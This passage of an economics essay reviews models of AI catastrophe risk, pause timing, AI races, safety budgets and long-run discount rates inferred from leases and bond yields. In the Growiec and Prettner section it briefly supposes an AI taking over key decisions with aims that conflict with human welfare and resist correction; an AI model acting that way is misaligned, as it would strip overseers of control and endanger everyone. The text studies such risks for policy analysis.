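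The monthly cap also allows more risk than it seems to. It is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. Staying at the cap for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table are much safer because they keep the hazard well below the cap most of the time.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgments rather than measurements. They include the 18 months, the 75 percent, the year of acceptable delay, and a fall in risk to 40 percent under a strict safety regime. Gan uses the last of these to infer how productive safety research is. Other forecasters put the risk far lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent. A lower full-speed risk would not change how productive safety research must be to keep the two promises, but only because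 Gan lowers the cap in proportion.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. If safety research had no effect, a rule that limited capability research and so stretched development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer.

### The cost of waiting to people alive today

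Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the cost of delay in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He considers only people now alive, gives them 40 more years on average without such AI, and supposes that it would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

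(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Life expectancy is a strange guide at such extremes, since it treats a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than 40 years for certain. Some of Bostrom's later models give less weight to additional years of life.

The choice is less stark if the launch can be delayed. At his mortality rate, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe, P, by more than 0.025 × (1 − P). Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If safety work cuts it by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years. If safety work cuts it by 90 percent a year, the best delay is 15 months, and if it cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year, it is best not to wait. If the risk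 starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about seven years.

These delays are short because Bostrom leaves out future generations. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) counts the background risk of losing humanity's future, instead of individual deaths, as the harm of waiting. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay in the three-year case becomes about 17 years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that the best timeline overall depends on factors he does not cover. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which in *Full speed ahead* he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

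Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, pausing for a year at the very start and putting the freed computing power into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. The best time to pause moves to about month nine only if stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive and half of what people learn early becomes useless. A late pause is dangerous in this scenario because people have to live with a powerful AI model while they wait.

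### When rivals will not wait

The main objection to all these plans is that no single planner is in charge, which Shulman also raised against the growth models. The option value example can show how a rival weakens the case for waiting. Suppose two countries each face the payoffs in its first row, and harm from either country's adoption falls fully on both. If both wait, each expects 80. If one adopts, the other can no longer avoid the expected loss of 60, so it expects only 20 from waiting but 30 from adopting.

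Each country therefore prefers to wait if it trusts the other to wait, and to adopt if it does not. A treaty that both sides could verify would be enough to keep both waiting, with 80 each. But if being first also brings an advantage worth 60, such as military superiority, a country that adopts while its rival waits expects 90, more than the 80 from waiting together. Both then adopt, and each ends up with 30.

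Currie's student draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) adds a race to Jones's model. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and the loser receives a smaller share of consumption. The leader has to use enough AI that the follower no longer thinks overtaking is worth the additional risk. In Jones's case with γ at 1, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner stops after 40 years. If the loser's penalty is 30 percent and the leader's advantage equals 1.8 years of AI use, the race continues for 139 years and the chance of extinction rises from 33 to 75 percent. With γ at 2, Currie's formula gives a rise from 4 to 12 percent. The formula omits the extra growth that the follower would gain by overtaking, so it probably understates the danger.

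Racing eventually stops because richer teams have less to gain from winning. If the leader's advantage is twice as large, or the penalty for losing is small enough, the leader can choose the planner's level of risk and still win. Safety research does not always help. Binder warns that selfish actors will accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so a safety technique that makes a launch look acceptable to them may lead them to launch when they should have waited.

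Gan's one-year limit on delay is a rough way to account for a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A fixed limit leaves out how the rival would respond. The rival might spend more to catch up sooner, or it might stop too if it also feared the technology and could verify the pause.

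## Cost-benefit estimates of spending on catastrophe prevention

If a government values each life saved at $10 million, it can calculate the monetary value of any reduction in extinction risk. In a country of 340 million people, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 34,000 lives on average, which is worth $340 billion. Estimating how much a given budget would reduce the risk is much harder. Under some kinds of uncertainty, the expected loss may not even be finite.

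### When expected losses have no limit

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how ordinary ignorance about the climate could make people willing to pay an unlimited amount for safety. The result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one extra, certain unit in the future. That amount depends on the expected value of c^(−γ), the marginal utility of future consumption c.

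If γ is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If the chance of k halvings falls off like a bell curve, it shrinks much faster than 4^k grows, and the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But nobody knows how wide the bell curve is for a climate that has never occurred. Averaging over the possible widths produces a fat tail, in which the chance of k halvings falls only as a power of k, such as 1/k⁴. Ten halvings then add about 105 to the sum, twenty add about 7 million, and the total is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the total stays infinite with any finite amount of data. Weitzman concluded that such uncertainty can easily matter more for climate policy than the discount rate.

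Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a γ of 2 and Jones's ū of 7, a year at one thousandth of today's consumption has a utility of −993, compared with 6 today. Falling to that level would be more than 160 times as bad as losing the year. If extinction, with a utility of zero, is the worst that can happen, a 1 percent chance of it lowers the expected value of the future by 1 percent. Weitzman also limited the loss, using a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. In his theorem, willingness to pay becomes infinite only as that figure does.

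### Several catastrophes at once

Even when every loss is finite, governments cannot set a budget for each danger separately. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed why in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), using a model in which disasters permanently reduce consumption. Suppose γ is 2 and there are two possible disasters. People would give up a third of their consumption forever to avert either one, and averting each costs 30 percent. Either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the most people would pay to avert both, w, satisfies

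1 / (1 − w) = 1 + ½ + ½

so w is 50 percent. The two projects together cost 51 percent, since the second takes 30 percent of the remaining 70. Doing both is therefore worse than doing neither. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so the second payment hurts more. The first project also makes future people richer on average, so they gain less from the second.

Removing one extinction risk makes removing another more valuable. With pure time preference at 1 percent a year and two separate extinction hazards of 1 percent a year each, the future is worth about 33 years of welfare at today's level. Removing one hazard raises this to 50 years, and removing the other as well raises it to 100. Removing the second hazard is worth three times as much as removing the first, because the future it protects is more likely to happen.

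### Jones's budget for AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that people would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

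In his model of AI risk, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. A single danger arrives at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability P(x). Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V, which the factor β discounts slightly. People maximise

u(c) + (1 − P(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

They should spend on safety until the last unit of consumption is worth as much as the risk it could remove, or u′(c) = −P′(x) · β · V. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

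s / (1 − s) = E · P · v

Here E is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, and v is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an E of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the right side is 1.8 percent.

The full model needs a curve for the effect of spending. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is impossible to remove, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the rest:

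P = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^G

G is total spending over the decade, in years of GDP. Jones's baseline counts only people alive today, and the best budget in it is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The last two columns of the table, which are not in his paper, use his inputs to compare the total cost with the value of the risk removed.

| Scenario | Jones's best budget (share of GDP per year) | Risk after spending | Total cost (years of GDP) | Value of risk removed (years of GDP) |
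|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 2.32 | 0.98 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 2.95 | 1.6 |

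In every row, the budget costs more than it is worth. In the baseline, each American would pay about $136,000 over ten years to lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which includes the safety benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. When all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. Including one future generation raises the best budget to about 2.7 percent. The 1.8 percent from the shorter formula, spread over a decade, is 0.18 percent a year, or about $56 billion.

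Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, such as an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP, which people often quote as his main result. A third of the runs gave a budget of zero, and 65 percent gave at least 1 percent. These runs use the same equation, so their budgets are probably too high as well. Jones repeated the figures in slides from August 2025, and the summary of the published chapter still says that spending at least 1 percent a year is justified in most cases.

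His more modest claim in the slides, that $100 billion a year is easy to justify, is better supported. Over ten years, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. The spending fails this test on the baseline curve only because the first trillion dollars of safety work reduces the risk so little on that curve.

### Pandemics and asteroids as comparisons

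In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the comparison with Covid. Covid caused identifiable deaths, and people knew what they were giving up to prevent them. AI risk is more speculative, and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals to reduce the risk would change how companies build AI. For scale, he puts US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

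Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas preventing extinction protects everyone, and she considers asteroid defence a closer comparison. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on it since 2015, including a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the danger, cutting the ten-year chance of an asteroid devastating the country by 0.0012 percentage points. By that guess, the spending saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones places on a life.

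This is weak evidence that Americans place a low value on preventing extinction. The $750,000 is an average cost, and the next $3 billion might save far fewer lives. Also, nearly half the risk in her calculation comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city but not kill everyone in the country. Still, the example gives us reason not to assume that governments will spend whatever a value-of-life calculation recommends.

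### A case based on people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a list of specific preventive measures. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to calculate a 17 percent risk over a century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. By this estimate, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is about 1 percent over the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

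"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that a set of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Because that share alone exceeds the cost, the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

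The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a reduction of 0.06 points, so the margin for error is modest. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, they break even at 0.025 points.

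The measures differ widely in cost and in the evidence for them, which is hard to see when they are evaluated as one package. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics. The historical record supports this spending. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The AI and nuclear measures lack a comparable historical record, but they cost at most $20 billion and would pay for themselves if they lowered the decade's risk by about one in 32,000.

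### The price of a guarantee

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a planner should accept from AI that can do all human work, and how much the planner would pay to be certain of safety. They find that the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent.

That limit is so low mainly because they place a very high value on being alive. Their results match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six years that Jones derives from the $10 million figure. If they used Jones's value and kept everything else the same, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

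Growiec and Prettner find that, with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so the loss would set people back by only about seven years of growth.

They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Spending has surely grown since then. More importantly, the price people would pay for certain safety can't be used directly as a budget for research that may fail. That budget also depends on how much risk the research removes, and their model has no term for this.

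### The probability and the effect of spending

Growiec and Prettner build the chance of an AI catastrophe from four probabilities:

p₁ · p₂ · (p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄)

The risk estimate combines four probabilities: that AI able to take over the main decisions arrives, that it does take them over, that its aims conflict with human welfare, and that initially good aims later go wrong and resist correction. Setting each to 50 percent gives a risk of 19 percent. The published estimates cited range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. Lashkari notes that answers to expert surveys can depend on how the questions are framed, and that critics have accused the best-known survey of favouring a pessimistic view.

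The probability of catastrophe matters because spending cannot remove more risk than exists, but even a low estimate can justify a substantial budget if the work is reasonably effective. Growiec and Prettner cite a panel of expert forecasters who put the risk at 0.38 percent. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 0.05 percent in a decade. Removing all of that decade's risk would be worth $1.7 trillion to Americans, so safety work that removed a tenth of it would justify spending $17 billion a year over that decade.

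The effect of spending is harder to estimate, because forecasts and surveys provide little evidence about it. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the same amount would lower it by at least 0.1 points, which is more than 20 times as much, and their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is more than 100 times as much. Some of this gap is reasonable, since Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics, which have well-understood precautions. But none of these figures comes from a measurement. At Jones's rate, Shulman and Thornley's package would return only about $29 billion.

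### Whether other projects could do as much

These calculations mostly count people alive today. People usually argue that preventing extinction deserves special priority because extinction would also prevent every future life, while humanity could recover from a smaller disaster. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests this argument with three population models. It compares disasters by dividing the share of all future lives lost by the share of current lives lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction and close to 0 for a smaller disaster from which humanity fully recovers.

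In Thomas Malthus's model, land and other natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, the population does not recover. For as long as those norms last, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1.

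The third model, by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, is the standard one for modern fertility. When workers become scarce, wages rise, so parents can afford more children but lose more income by taking time to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13 percent, while a larger loss leads to a permanent decline that is greater than the initial loss. The ratio is highest, and above 1, for disasters that kill about 35 percent of people. If a war destroys half the population and half the capital, wages do not change, and the loss is permanent and proportional.

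Saving lives today can also add future lives if it makes later generations larger. Alexandrie and Eden combine malaria nets, at about $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of new capital for each survivor, which keeps capital per person the same. If the future holds 10^24 lives and the population stays proportionally larger forever, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10^11 lives. A published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity is 2 × 10^8 lives.

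The two parts of this calculation are inconsistent. With 8 billion people alive at a time, 10^24 lives would take about 10^16 years, hundreds of thousands of times the present age of the universe. A future that large would require enormous expansion, probably into space, and available resources would eventually limit it. The Malthusian model describes this situation, and in that model the extra lives saved today would make no lasting difference. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the estimate literally and accept that Malthusian futures may contain most of the value.

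Their ratio is also a guide to the best use of money only if governments already spend on each danger until another dollar on any of them would benefit people alive today equally. If Shulman and Thornley are right that governments neglect the largest catastrophes, cheap ways of preventing them remain. The models still weaken the claim that only extinction has permanent effects, particularly if birth rates stay low and resources do not limit the population.

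### Why governments may spend too little

Protection from extinction is a global public good because it covers everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Countries therefore have an incentive to free-ride on each other's spending, as they do on each other's safety rules. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not fund it alone, although a group of countries sharing the cost would benefit.

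Chevalier finds this pattern in asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because slowing development also means giving up income.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that AI companies keep racing partly because each one thinks it may be safer than the others. Among other measures, he suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would also make companies pay for some of the danger they create, but a tax in only one country would leave its rivals free to continue.

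About 80 percent of the American life-years in Shulman and Thornley's calculation belong to people already alive, so future people's inability to vote or pay for their own protection explains less of the shortfall than it might seem to. Chevalier suggests that voters may instead have trouble judging small, uncertain risks and so put little pressure on governments to reduce them.

Leaving future people out of a standard cost-benefit analysis matters more for projects that do little for anyone alive today, such as remote refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. The analysis gives these projects little value. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay out of concern for their descendants, because voters would not support the sacrifices needed to give future lives their full weight.

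## Discount rates in surveys, markets and government rules

In practice, discounting depends on how much people care about later generations and whether they expect those generations to exist and be rich. Economists have looked for evidence of both in expert opinion, house prices, bond yields and the rules governments set for their own projects.

### What experts recommend

In a survey published in 2001, Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which real interest rate to use in judging measures against climate change. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3 percent and a mean of about 4. Weitzman treated the spread as uncertainty about the right rate and averaged the discount factors, as in his example with 1 and 7 percent. If the answers have mean m and standard deviation s, and follow a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the rate for one more year of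 delay in year t is

r(t) = m / (1 + t·s²/m)

The economists' answers to Weitzman's survey had a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which implies a discount rate that falls to 1.2 percent at year 100 and 0.5 percent at year 300. Combining the answers this way makes sense if there is one true rate and each economist is guessing at it. But much of the disagreement is ethical, and because Weitzman asked only one question, his survey can't distinguish an economist who cares less about future people from one who expects them to be rich.

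In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked about each part of the discount rate separately. They wrote to 627 scholars who had published on the subject in leading economics journals, and 185 gave numbers. They asked the scholars to imagine advising an international organisation on projects whose effects last more than 100 years.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
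| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |

More than three quarters of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues found a rate of 2 percent acceptable. Most did not derive their recommended rates from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own ρ, γ and g into the formula, the results averaged 3.5 percent, 1.2 percentage points above what the same experts recommended. Many explained in comments that they had lowered the rate because growth is uncertain or nature will become scarcer.

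Agreement on a 2 percent discount rate is much less useful for valuing the prevention of extinction than for valuing climate damage. Suppose one expert has a ρ of zero, a γ of 1.25 and expects growth of 1.6 percent, while another has a ρ of 2 percent and expects no growth. Both discount a future dollar at 2 percent. But if the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and welfare stays steady, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare to the first expert and 48 to the second. The experts surveyed disagreed widely about ρ. The most common answer was zero, and 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less, but the mean was 1.1 percent. The survey had no separate question about extinction, so some of these answers may include an allowance for it, as Stern's value of ρ did.

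Frikk Nesje and the same team later surveyed philosophers and gave their main finding in the title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Here too, agreement about climate policy is poor evidence of agreement about what a future life is worth.

### Leases that last for centuries

Bonds rarely run for more than 50 years, but some property contracts run for much longer. In Britain and Singapore, many people buy a home as a leasehold, which gives them the property for a fixed term of 99 to 999 years. A freehold lasts forever. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of leaseholds and freeholds, adjusting for differences between the properties.

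The difference in price between a freehold and a lease of T years is what buyers will pay today for all the rent after year T. If rents grow at rate n and buyers discount them at rate r, that difference, as a share of the freehold price, is

e^(−(r − n)T)

Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases sold for at least 10 percent less than equivalent freeholds, and inferred a discount rate below 2.6 percent for rent a century away. If rents grow at 0.7 percent a year, a discount rate of 2.6 percent would make a 100-year lease 15 percent cheaper than a freehold, while a rate of 5 percent would make it only 1.4 percent cheaper. Leases with more than 700 years left sold for about as much as freeholds, so a general aversion to leaseholds does not explain the discount.

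Rent in the twenty-second century can affect today's home prices even if no buyer cares about the people who will be alive then. A childless couple who plan to sell in ten years will still pay more for a freehold, because the next buyer will pay more for it, and so will the buyer after that. Prices may also be wrong for a long time because, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out, an investor who thinks land is overpriced has no easy way to bet against it.

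The leases also put only a loose upper limit on how likely buyers thought extinction was. The buyers' discount rate reflects extinction risk, impatience and the risk that rents will be lower than expected. Even an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would be compatible with a discount rate below 2.6 percent.

### The interest-rate test of AI expectations

A more direct test uses inflation-protected government bonds. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now, and when fewer people save, borrowers have to pay higher interest rates.

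Suppose you think humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out next year. If you borrow $10 at zero interest, you expect to repay only $5. Lending would be worthwhile only at an interest rate of at least 100 percent.

Their original post, from January 2023, puts forecasts of AI into the model. With a γ of 1, a ρ of 1 percent and ordinary growth of 1.8 percent, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent without advanced AI. Each year there is some chance that advanced AI arrives. It then either kills everyone, with a probability of 15 percent, or raises growth to 30 percent a year.

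| Forecast for transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and no rate in their data had ever exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that market prices strongly contradicted the view that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

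The results follow a simple pattern. Once this AI arrives, a dollar paid much later is worth almost nothing to the investor, who is either dead or extremely rich. So a 30-year bond gets nearly all its value from the cases in which AI has not yet arrived. If P is the chance that it arrives within T years, the real rate rises by roughly

−ln(1 − P) / T

This is why the AI's safety has little effect on interest rates in the model. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100 percent moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. High rates could therefore show that investors expected an extreme outcome, but not whether they expected great wealth or extinction.

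The formula also implies that some substantial risks would change rates too little for the test to detect. A 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 30 years adds about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, if it meant extinction, would add about a tenth of a point. By comparison, the US 30-year real rate rose by two full points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

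The evidence that real interest rates respond to expected growth is reasonably good. Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. That is about half the response the model assumes, and expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

Nobody has measured how discount rates respond to extinction risk. The closest evidence concerns individuals' decisions about saving and education. In Malawi, people invested more in education and saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Cold War surveys, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less.

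### Yields in 2026 and around AI releases

Long real yields were still low in 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, report British real yields for June of 1.7 percent at 10 years, 2.2 percent at 30 years and 2 percent at 40 years. These are far above the −2.4 percent at which Britain sold a 50-year bond in 2021, but far below what a confident forecast of explosive growth would imply. The probability of transformative AI that can be inferred from them depends on what yields would have been without AI. The formula implies a 9 percent chance within 30 years if the 30-year yield would have been 1.9 percent, and a 26 percent chance if it would have been 1.2 percent. Economists cannot estimate that baseline precisely enough to tell which is right.

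Measuring changes in yields over a few weeks avoids the baseline problem. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, they compare changes in US government bond yields around those dates with changes around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years.

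Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted at least six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced changes this extreme about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in a window of 30 days. A second test, which allows one laboratory's release to prompt another's, gave 8 and 15 percent, respectively.

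Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and for the other 13 it moved later. The declines in yields were concentrated around those 17 releases, which seemed to be good news about AI progress. In the shorter window, random dates matched these declines less than 1 percent of the time. Removing any three dates or controlling for other economic news did not change the direction of the result.

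The simple theory predicts the opposite for news that AI is coming sooner. Taken literally, it implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.9 percent or more in late 2022, when the whole 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi also show that a falling chance of extinction or limitless wealth cannot be the only cause. Either outcome would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices, but that ratio moved at long maturities.

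Something about AI releases may well affect bond yields, but the size of the effect is hard to take at face value. Long US yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so larger forces must have outweighed any declines around the releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also finds that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

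### Three readings of low interest rates

The first reading is that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth. Other markets give a different impression. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from the largest technology companies' spending on AI.

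Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, if so, betting against US government bonds could earn about $1 trillion in total, and it would be odd for professional traders to leave so much money unclaimed. But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, which could take years, and a trader may run out of money first. If an AI killed everyone without warning, the bet would never pay, whereas people who had borrowed to spend earlier would have benefited before the catastrophe.

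The third possibility is that interest rates cannot show whether investors expect fast growth from AI, because AI could raise growth while keeping rates low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while people who hold safe bonds do not share in the gains and save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), instead found that interest rates rise substantially, because households compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, when wealth will determine how much AI labour they control.

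A key question is therefore whose expectations set the price of a safe bond. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality would not matter much, because the people who expected to become rich would dominate the market. In Maresca's later model, the people left behind set the price. Björkegren's result would fit Maresca's model if investors expect the gains from open models to be more widely shared, although this is only one possible explanation.

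Government finances may matter too. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because faster growth brings in more tax. If markets fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Growth could also come mainly from new products, which would keep an extra dollar valuable to people who were already rich, giving them a reason to save.

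These objections all concern growth. Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of death raises real rates in every standard class of model they examined. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect extinction soon than that they do not expect a boom. Even so, low rates rule out only a large and imminent danger. Fear of a catastrophe that left poor survivors would lower rates, since people save more when they fear being poor, so an investor who feared both extinction and poverty might accept an ordinary interest rate.

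### Official discount rates

The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects, includes an explicit allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate. The rate of 3.5 percent is made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth and 1 percent for catastrophic risk, and was still in use when Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026. For health, the Treasury leaves out the growth term, arguing that a year of life does not lose value as people get richer. The health rate is therefore 1.5 percent, two thirds of which is the allowance for catastrophe.

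The Treasury's allowance of 1 percent a year covers more than the risk of extinction. As a chance of extinction alone, it would be more than five times Ord's estimate for all existential risks together. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the example of natural disasters that disrupt a project, and adds a small premium because most projects pay off best when the country is already doing well. These risks might justify reducing the estimated benefits of a road, but the same allowance makes little sense for a programme to prevent catastrophes. It removes 39 percent of the value of a life saved in 50 years, partly because of the kind of danger the programme exists to reduce.

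Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate independently, recommend dropping the allowance. In its place they put an adjustment for rare disasters with the opposite sign:

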